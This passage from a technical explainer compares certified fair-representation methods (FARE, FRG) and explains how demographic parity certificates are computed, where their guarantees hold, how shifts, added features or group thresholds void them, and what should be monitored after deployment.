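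A tree with few leaves is also easy to inspect. One encoder for the national data had six cells, an accuracy of 75.1 percent and a measured gap of 0.005. One of its cells contained people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

In an experiment on the Health data, the original head had an accuracy of 79.3 percent and a gap of 26.2 percent, and the certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1 percent. Another 24 heads were then trained on the same encoder, including logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and neural networks. Half predicted the label, and the other half predicted age group, which makes the gap as large as possible. Some of the heads trained for accuracy had larger gaps than the original, and those trained to predict age group had larger gaps still, but all 24 gaps stayed below the certified bound.

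The experiment is a useful check on the calculation, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it. If the certificate is correct, an untested head of any kind must also stay below the limit. The experiment also shows that the guarantee is weak in this case, since it allows one age group to receive positive predictions 39 percentage points more often than the other.

### Certificates on new tasks

Jovanović and colleagues then tested the Health encoders on five labels not used in training, each for a category of medical condition. For each method, they looked for the most accurate head with a measured gap of at most 0.20, and then at most 0.05. FCRL is the method of Gupta and colleagues, FNF uses the reversible encoders mentioned above, and sIPM limits an integral probability metric. A dash means the method never met the limit.

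| Label | Limit on the measured gap | FARE's certificate | FARE | FCRL | FNF | sIPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 0.20 | 0.73 | 79.3% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| MISCHRT | 0.05 | 0.57 | 78.7% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| NEUMENT | 0.20 | 0.72 | 73.2% | 72.4% | 71.9% | 76.6% |
| NEUMENT | 0.05 | 0.43 | 72.1% | 71.4% | 71.7% | – |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.20 | 0.55 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.9% | 78.3% |
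| ARTHSPIN | 0.05 | 0.12 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 68.5% | – |
| METAB3 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 69.8% | 69.2% | 75.0% | – |
| METAB3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 66.1% | 65.3% | – | – |
| MSC2A3 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 67.4% | 70.5% | 73.0% | – |
| MSC2A3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 63.0% | – | – | – |

FARE was the only method that met both limits on all five labels, though it was often less accurate than the best alternative at the looser limit. In the second row, the chosen head had a gap of at most 0.05, but the certificate for the same encoder was 0.57, so the producer could not rule out a very unfair head. Only three of the ten rows had a strong guarantee, with a certificate of 0.12. On the labels in those rows, moving from the looser limit to the stricter one lowered FARE's accuracy by 3.7 to 4.9 points.

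### Testing a neural encoder once

In FRG, the method of Luo and colleagues, the producer first chooses a limit ε on every head's gap and an allowed probability δ of exceeding that limit. The algorithm then returns either an encoder or the message "No Solution Found". Methods that let the user set such a limit and probability are called *Seldonian* algorithms.

FRG divides the data into two parts and works in three stages:

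1. **Candidate selection.** On the first part, FRG trains a neural encoder with a decoder, so that Z keeps as much of the record as possible. At the same time it predicts whether the encoder would pass the final test, using an adversary that takes between one and ten gradient steps after each change to the encoder. Because this stage uses the same people over and over, its predictions are too optimistic, so FRG multiplies the predicted upper limit by a factor, normally 2.
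2. **Adversarial inference.** FRG freezes the candidate and trains an adversary to predict S from Z, still on the first part of the data.
3. **The fairness test.** FRG applies the adversary to the second part, which neither network has seen, and computes a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the upper limit on the absolute difference is at most ε, it releases the encoder.

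For the test, FRG pairs people from the two groups and subtracts the adversary's prediction for one from its prediction for the other. Suppose the insurer sets ε = 0.08 and δ = 0.10, and has 2,000 pairs. The adversary predicts "70 or over" for 54 percent of the older patients and 49 percent of the younger ones. The difference is 0.05, and a Student's t interval adds 0.026. The upper limit of 0.076 is below ε, so the encoder passes. With 1,000 pairs, the limit would be 0.087, and FRG would return "No Solution Found" for the same encoder.

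The t interval assumes that the average difference is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption, but it would add 0.055 instead of 0.026 in the example with 2,000 pairs. Luo and colleagues tried it and found it too conservative for their datasets.

### Why covariance measures the gap

To make the adversary as strong as possible, FRG uses an identity that links the demographic parity gap to the *covariance* between the guess Ŷ and the attribute S, defined as E[ŶS] − E[Ŷ]E[S]. Let π be the share of people with S = 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the rates of positive guesses in the two groups. Then E[ŶS] = πr₁ and E[Ŷ] = πr₁ + (1 − π)r₀, so

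Cov(Ŷ, S) = πr₁ − π × [πr₁ + (1 − π)r₀] = π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₀)

The variance of S is π(1 − π). Dividing by it gives

demographic parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S)

The gap is the absolute covariance divided by the variance of S. The encoder cannot change that variance, so the adversary with the largest absolute covariance also has the largest gap. In the nursing example, if 20 percent of patients are 70 or over, the variance is 0.16. Acceptance rates of 24 and 45 percent give an absolute covariance of 0.0336, and 0.0336 / 0.16 is 0.21, the gap from the first table of rates.

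The identity gives the right target, but training may not reach it. Luo and colleagues train with cross-entropy in their experiments, despite its weakness when one group is small, and describe the result as approximately optimal.

### Why FRG doesn't try again

If a candidate fails, FRG doesn't train and test another. An encoder that breaks the limit can still pass by luck, with probability up to δ. If a producer tested ten such encoders at δ = 0.10, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passed could reach 65 percent. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. A producer who wants up to ten attempts can plan for them by testing each at δ = 0.01, but then each test is harder to pass.

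FARE has the same problem if a producer certifies many trees on the same data and releases the one with the lowest certificate. The stated 95 percent confidence applies only to a tree chosen beforehand.

FRG's confidence level means that the procedure releases an unfair encoder in at most a share δ of all runs, including runs that release nothing. The share of released encoders that are unfair can be higher. If the first stage proposed only unfair candidates, FRG would reject at least 90 percent of them at δ = 0.10, but every encoder it released would be unfair. A regulator should therefore ask how often the procedure finds no solution.

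### What the experiments found

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Protected attribute | Limits tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 41,000 | Gender | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Heritage Health | 55,000 | Gender | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Income (California) | 195,000 | Marital status, five groups | 0.16 to 0.48 |

They set δ to 0.10 and trained every method 20 times on different random training sets. They then trained heads on each encoder for one or two ordinary tasks, plus one head to predict the protected attribute. The comparison included LAFTR, FCRL, FARE, the conditional method of Zhao and colleagues, and two methods that penalise mutual information.

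FRG's heads stayed within the limit in at least 90 percent of trials, and FRG returned an encoder in at least 90 percent of trials. Most of the other methods broke the limit more often, especially when it was strict and the head predicted the protected attribute, even though Luo and colleagues had chosen each method's settings to meet the limit on validation data wherever possible. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its heads tended to be less accurate than FRG's when the limit was strict. Some of the less reliable methods had a better balance between accuracy and the average gap on the Health and Income data.

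The exact figures for one demanding case, the Adult data with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, show the effect of the first-stage safety factor. The AUC is for the income task.

| Safety factor | Share of runs with a solution | AUC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0% | – | – |
| 1.75 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.25 and above | 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

When the factor was too small, no candidate passed the test, and when it was too large, every candidate passed but its representations were useless for predicting income. Even at the best setting, the representations carried only a weak signal about income.

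Twenty trials are too few to confirm that a failure rate is at most 10 percent. A method that never fails in 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of almost 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. More importantly, Luo and colleagues counted failures only among the heads they trained, so they could have missed a worse head that FRG's adversary also missed.

The small test set is another reason for caution. On the Adult data it held about 2,500 people, roughly 820 of them women. If each person is used once and the adversary guesses at random, the interval alone extends to about 0.04, the strictest limit in the main experiment. An encoder can generally pass at that limit only if the adversary's output varies less, for example because it nearly always guesses "man" or gives almost everyone the same probability. Such an adversary may have found nothing because it was badly trained.

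### Which guarantee covers every head

FRG's proof assumes that the adversary in the test is optimal. If it isn't, the test limits the gap of only one head, the adversary itself. For example, with a threshold adversary, a limit of 0.05 and enough test data, FRG would pass the encoder that gives one group even numbers and the other odd numbers. More test data would only make the measurement of this inadequate adversary's gap more precise. Luo and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations, but their abstract states the guarantee for every downstream prediction without mentioning it.

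*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) presented an earlier version of FRG that tested an upper bound on the mutual information between Z and S. Because this mutual information limits every head's gap, the test did not need an adversary. The 2025 paper explains the move away from this approach. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.20 on the Adult data, the mutual information had to be below about 0.0044 nats, and the bound also counts useful information about X. The resulting encoders had gaps near zero, much smaller than the limit required, and relatively low accuracy.

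The worst head's demographic parity gap equals the total variation (TV), as the proof of the bound showed. Luo and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they also reject TV as an alternative because no known function relates it to the gap. The obstacle to using TV is estimating it when Z is continuous, which FARE avoids by using cells.

FARE's optimal adversary requires no training. With a few dozen cells, the producer can write down the best guess in each one and bound its accuracy directly, so the certificate covers every head, whatever its architecture. In exchange, the representation is coarser and the limit is higher. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the target ε, and several values of ε led to the same certificate because the trees changed only in large steps.

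FRG's tighter bounds, which its paper presents as an advantage, don't measure the same thing as FARE's. FRG's bound leaves out the risk that a better adversary exists, which nobody has quantified. FARE's bound covers everything except the stated 5 percent. A producer who has to give a regulator a guarantee against hostile consumers needs a bound like FARE's. FRG is better suited to a producer who wants a richer representation and can accept a careful held-out test as strong evidence, but not proof.

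A third option is to train a neural encoder with FRG's first stage and then round its output to a fixed set of cells, for example by assigning each representation to the nearest of 100 reference points. Consumers would receive only the cell number. The producer could count the possible prediction heads as above and certify the measured TV plus 0.12, using 10,000 fresh people from each group, without assuming anything about the adversary. Rounding would reduce accuracy somewhat, and neither paper measures by how much.

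## What keeps the guarantee in use and what voids it

Suppose the insurer certifies an encoder at 0.05 and gives the representation to several firms. The guarantee then depends on two conditions. Each decision must depend only on Z, apart from randomness that is independent of age given Z, and the patients in each age group must have the distribution of Z that the insurer measured. If a use breaks either condition, the gap may still be small, but the certificate no longer guarantees that it is.

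### What a firm may do with Z

A firm can train any head, retrain it every week or replace it with a larger model without losing the guarantee, because TV bounds the gap in acceptance rates between groups for every set of representations a head might accept. The firm can also average several heads or require two of them to agree, because the combination is also a function of Z.

Changing the threshold for everyone is just as safe. If a head gives each patient a score and the firm accepts scores above t, each value of t defines one set of accepted representations. Even a firm that searched for the threshold with the largest gap could not exceed the bound.

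The guarantee also covers ranking if applicants are independent draws from the certified population. Suppose the firm gives its 50 monthly places to the applicants with the highest scores. Whether a patient gets a place then depends on that patient's Z and on the other applicants' scores. Because applicants are independent, the other scores carry no information about this patient's age, so they play the same role as the lottery number in the proof. Averaged over many months, the two groups' chances of a place differ by at most 0.05.

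Unlike an equalized odds certificate, a demographic parity certificate also holds when a head predicts a new label, because its bound does not involve Y.

### What breaks the dependence on Z alone

The guarantee does not cover a head that takes S as an input, because that head can return S itself. Setting a different threshold for each group also makes the decision depend on S. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both age groups, so the TV between the groups' scores is zero. If a firm accepts younger patients who score above 0.5 and older patients who score above 0.7, it accepts 50 percent of the younger group and 30 percent of the older group, a gap of 0.20.

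Separate thresholds for each group can also reduce a gap. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, choose them to restore demographic parity after a population has changed. But a firm that does this has to measure its own gap, because the producer's certificate does not cover a head that uses S.

Thresholds that differ by branch are easier to overlook. Suppose a firm has two branches, and in each one the scores of younger and older applicants have the same distribution. One branch accepts 60 percent of applicants and the other accepts 20 percent. If 80 percent of younger applicants and 30 percent of older applicants go to the first branch, the firm accepts 52 percent of younger applicants and 32 percent of older ones. The branch acts as an added feature, even though it is never an input to the model. A caseworker who meets the applicants and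 can overrule the head adds information in the same way.

Fine-tuning the encoder voids the guarantee for a different reason. It changes the encoder's weights to suit the firm's task, so the firm no longer uses the encoder that the producer certified. Training new layers on top of Z, by contrast, is ordinary head training. Fine-tuning also requires the raw records, and training for accuracy will tend to bring back any proxies for age that help predict the label. The producer can void its own certificate with a much smaller change, such as a new way of filling in missing values.

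### Two columns that are safe only apart

Added features cause the most trouble because each one can pass a fairness check on its own. In the coin-toss example among the proof's premises, a second column recorded whether the coin matched the patient's age group. Let W record a mismatch instead, so that W = Z xor S, which is 1 when exactly one of Z and S is 1. If the two groups are the same size, each of these rows contains a quarter of the patients:

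| Z | W | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither Z nor W separates the groups on its own, but S = Z xor W, so a head that accepts patients whose Z and W differ accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0.

Lechner and colleagues prove a general version for equalized odds. Adding a feature never makes the worst head fairer, because every old head is still available. How much unfairness it adds depends on the other features, and two features that each have a worst-case unfairness of 0 alone can have a worst-case unfairness of 1 together. Their example has eight equally likely people, two for each combination of group and label. Each feature is 1 for one person in every pair, so neither alone separates the groups. But the two features are equal for everyone in one group and differ for everyone in the other, which is the xor pattern repeated within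 each label. They note that the same argument works for demographic parity.

So a firm learns nothing useful by testing W alone. It needs to know how much W reveals about S among people with the same Z:

TV of (Z, W) ≤ TV of Z + average over Z of (TV of W given Z)

In the xor example, the last term is 1. If W is independent of S given Z, the term is zero and the firm may use W freely, even if W on its own is correlated with age. A noisy copy of Z is one such W.

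Two producers can create the same problem without knowing it. An insurer and a pharmacy chain might each certify a representation at 0.05, but a firm that links the two files by patient could build a head with a gap close to 1. Ruling this out requires certifying the two representations together.

### For every useful head there is a bad population

The second condition is harder to enforce, because populations change without anyone breaking a rule. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation is safe against every such change. Take any head that does not treat everybody alike and any division of people into two non-empty groups. There is then a population on which the head's demographic parity gap is above 0.9. The proof is short:

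1. There is always one person from each group such that the two get different decisions. If the head treats everyone in group 0 alike, someone in group 1 must get the opposite decision, or the head would treat everybody alike. If the head accepts some of group 0 and rejects others, pick anyone in group 1 and then someone in group 0 with the opposite decision.
2. Consider a population in which half of the people are like the first person and half are like the second. The head accepts all of one group and none of the other, so its gap is 1.

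Any representation with at least two values allows such a head. Lechner and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for a fair representation that a producer can build once and others can safely use for any task. They prove a similar result for equalized odds when the labelling rule stays fixed and only the population changes.

The theorem is consistent with the certificates because it concerns all possible populations, while each certificate covers only a stated one. For example, the four-cell encoder fails on a population whose younger patients are all in cell 1 and whose older patients are all in cell 4, but the certificate does not guarantee the insurer's limit of 0.10 for that population.

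Lechner and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that a fixed population is rare in practice, since applicants differ between universities, programmes and years, and borrowers differ between branches, loan sizes and dates. The objection is serious, but its strength depends on how much real populations shift, which a producer can measure.

### Adding the shift to the bound

Let hₛ be the total variation distance between group s's old and new distributions of Z. By the triangle inequality,

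new gap of any head ≤ old TV + h₀ + h₁

If the insurer certified 0.05 and the two groups have moved by 0.04 and 0.10, the new limit is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.19, which still covers every head. The gap reaches this limit only if the groups move apart in the worst possible way. If both move in the same direction, the gap may hardly change.

Changes in base rates are a common source of such shifts. Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a hospital that trained a model on data from 2019 and finds in 2023 that a disease has become more common in one group. They assume that the records of people with the same group and label still look the same, so only the base rates have changed. If group s's base rate moves from pₛ to pₛ′, its distribution of Z changes by

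(pₛ′ − pₛ) × [P(Z | Y = 1, S = s) − P(Z | Y = 0, S = s)]

hₛ is therefore at most the change in the base rate. A disease that becomes more common by 4 percentage points among younger patients and 10 points among older ones gives the shifts in the example above. If the assumption holds, the insurer could calculate this bound from published disease rates without any new records.

A limit for one known head can be tighter. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) prove that under this kind of shift, each group adds to the gap at most its change in base rate times the difference between the head's true and false positive rates. Suppose the nursing head has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent in both groups, and the base rates rise from 20 to 24 percent and from 50 to 60 percent. The old gap was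 0.21, so the new limit is 0.21 + 0.7 × (0.04 + 0.10), or about 0.31. The actual new gap is about 0.25, which is below the limit because both groups' acceptance rates rose.

This head's equalized odds gap stays at zero because error rates do not depend on base rates. Asiaee and Aryan prove this in general. They also prove that a head that can tell the labels apart in both groups cannot keep exact demographic parity when base rates change, unless the changes offset each other. A change in base rates can therefore void a demographic parity certificate but not an equalized odds certificate, and a new label can void only the latter.

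Luo and colleagues write that their demographic parity guarantee can account for label shift because it assumes nothing about the labels. This is true if only the labels change. But when a disease becomes more common, the features of the records change too, and Luo and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

### Group sizes and filters

The bound still holds when only the groups' relative sizes change, because the proof's premises allow for this. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that the overall acceptance rate can change. For example, if a model accepts 80 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1, its overall acceptance rate is 72 percent when group 1 is a fifth of the population and 60 percent when it is half. The demographic parity gap is 0.40 in both cases.

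Demographic parity compares acceptance rates between groups, so it does not depend on the groups' relative sizes. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which a producer's training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local bank branch has 80 and 37 loan applicants. They argue that the branch's ratio is the relevant one, but a branch that accepts half of each group satisfies demographic parity under either ratio. The guarantee depends on whether the branch's applicants from each group resemble the people from that group in the producer's training set.

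The mix within a group matters. If patients over 90 go from 5 to 15 percent of the older group, h₁ can reach 0.10. When group sizes change in practice, the mix within groups usually changes too. Taturyan and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to keep its overall acceptance rate level whatever the racial composition. On 11 other states the rate still varied somewhat, which they attribute to differences other than racial composition.

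Filtering applicants before they reach the head also counts as a shift, even if the filter uses only Z. Suppose a firm using the earlier four-cell encoder first screens out everyone in cells 2 and 3, leaving half of each age group. Of those who remain, 80 percent of the younger applicants and 60 percent of the older ones are in cell 1, so a head that accepts cell 1 has a gap of 0.20, twice the certified limit. Measured over all applicants, the acceptance rates are 40 and 30 percent, and the original bound holds. In general, a filter on Z can raise the limit to TV divided by the larger of the two groups' pass rates.

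A filter that uses other information can do more damage. Let Z again be a fair coin toss in both groups. If doctors refer all younger patients but only those older patients with Z = 1, a head that accepts patients with Z = 1 will accept half of the younger referrals and all of the older ones. A head can also change the population it runs on. Chen and colleagues point out that would-be borrowers may change their records or stop applying once they learn how a lender decides.

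### One batch is not the population

The bound limits acceptance rates in a population. In a single batch of applicants, the observed rates also vary by chance. Take the branch with 80 and 37 applicants, and suppose the true acceptance rate is 0.5 in both groups. The standard error of the observed gap is

√(0.25/80 + 0.25/37) ≈ 0.10

Even though the true gap is zero, about 60 percent of such batches would show a gap above 0.05, and about 5 percent would show one of 0.20 or more. Keeping chance gaps below 0.05 in 95 percent of batches would take about 770 applicants from each group. One month's result at a small branch, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence for or against a certificate.

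Measured fairness can vary even between larger batches. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, trained a classifier once per dataset and measured its fairness on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people each. The results varied widely on some datasets, including one of home-equity credit applications.

### Tests under real and simulated shift

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE under a mild shift by training it on Californian census data from 2015 and evaluating it on data from 2015 and 2016. In a second test, they deleted up to 10 percent of the values in national data and filled the gaps with averages or the most common values. They report "some degradation" in both tests and suggest further study. The first test covers only a one-year shift in one state, so it gives little evidence about how FARE would perform in another state or over a decade of use.

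Chen and colleagues tested larger shifts on about 1.6 million census records, with sex as the protected attribute and income above $50,000 as the label. They moved models from one state to another, and from 2014 to 2018 within a state. The shift over time was mainly in the base rates, and the bound for such shifts overestimated the change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude. The shift between states was mainly in the features, and the demographic parity bound for that case was useful only for some decision thresholds.

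Ehyaei and colleagues include the shift in the certificate by bounding a given classifier's unfairness on every population within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the sample. Each person's features may change, but their group and label stay fixed, so the method does not allow for changes in base rates. In the simplest version, no one's features move by more than δ, so only people within δ of the decision boundary can get a different decision. If 2 percent of the population is that close and the smaller group makes up 20 percent, the shift adds at most 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 to the bound.

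This limit does not carry over to every head, because another head's boundary could be elsewhere. If the encoder sorts people into cells, its producer can adapt the idea, because a small change in someone's data matters only if it moves them to another cell. Suppose the encoder is a tree that splits patients only by whether they have at most 12 prescriptions, and a new billing system changes each count by at most one. Only patients with 12 or 13 prescriptions can switch cells. If they make up 2 percent of the younger group and 3 percent of the older one, adding those shares raises a certificate of 0.05 to 0.10 for every head.

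### What to state and what to monitor

Chen and colleagues conclude that fairness guarantees "must be accompanied by bounds on their robustness to distribution shift". A usable certificate should state:

- the exact version of the encoder, including any preprocessing, rounding or noise
- the fairness criterion, the groups and, for equalized odds, the label
- the limit, the confidence level, the sample size, and whether the limit covers every head or relies on a trained adversary
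- the population, with its place, dates and any selection that took place before the producer collected the records
- the inputs a head may use, with a ban on S, group thresholds, fine-tuning and linked data unless the producer has certified the combination
- the room left for shift (for example, a promise of 0.10 that rests on a certificate of 0.05 holds as long as h₀ + h₁ is at most 0.05)
- an expiry date

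After the handover, someone has to check that the conditions still hold. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) treat fairness as a property to monitor while a system runs. They find that the right monitoring method depends on how the environment changes and how much confidence the user needs. *FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that checks fairness rules on a stream of decisions and plots the results.

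Detecting slow drift requires adding up small excesses. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses a cumulative sum that grows whenever the demographic parity gap exceeds 0.11 and triggers an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.13 would trigger the alert at the sixth observation. The evaluation used simulated drift, so the rule has not yet been tested on real drift. A producer would set both thresholds based on its own certificate and typical batch size.

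The producer and the firms should monitor:

- **The distribution of Z in each group.** This needs S but no labels, and it is the only check here that protects heads nobody has built yet. With enough fresh records, the producer can issue a new certificate directly, which avoids adding up shifts. Twelve monthly certificates with a joint confidence of 95 percent each need an allowed error of 0.05/12.
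- **Each head's acceptance rates by group**, with their standard errors. Firms that do not hold S need the producer or a trusted third party to do this.
- **Base rates**, which can warn of a shift before anyone has enough new records to measure it.
- **The route into the system**, including new referral rules, pre-screening, coding practices and ways of handling missing values.
- **The inputs and thresholds of every head in use**, since a new column or a branch-level threshold can void the guarantee while the distribution of Z stays exactly the same.
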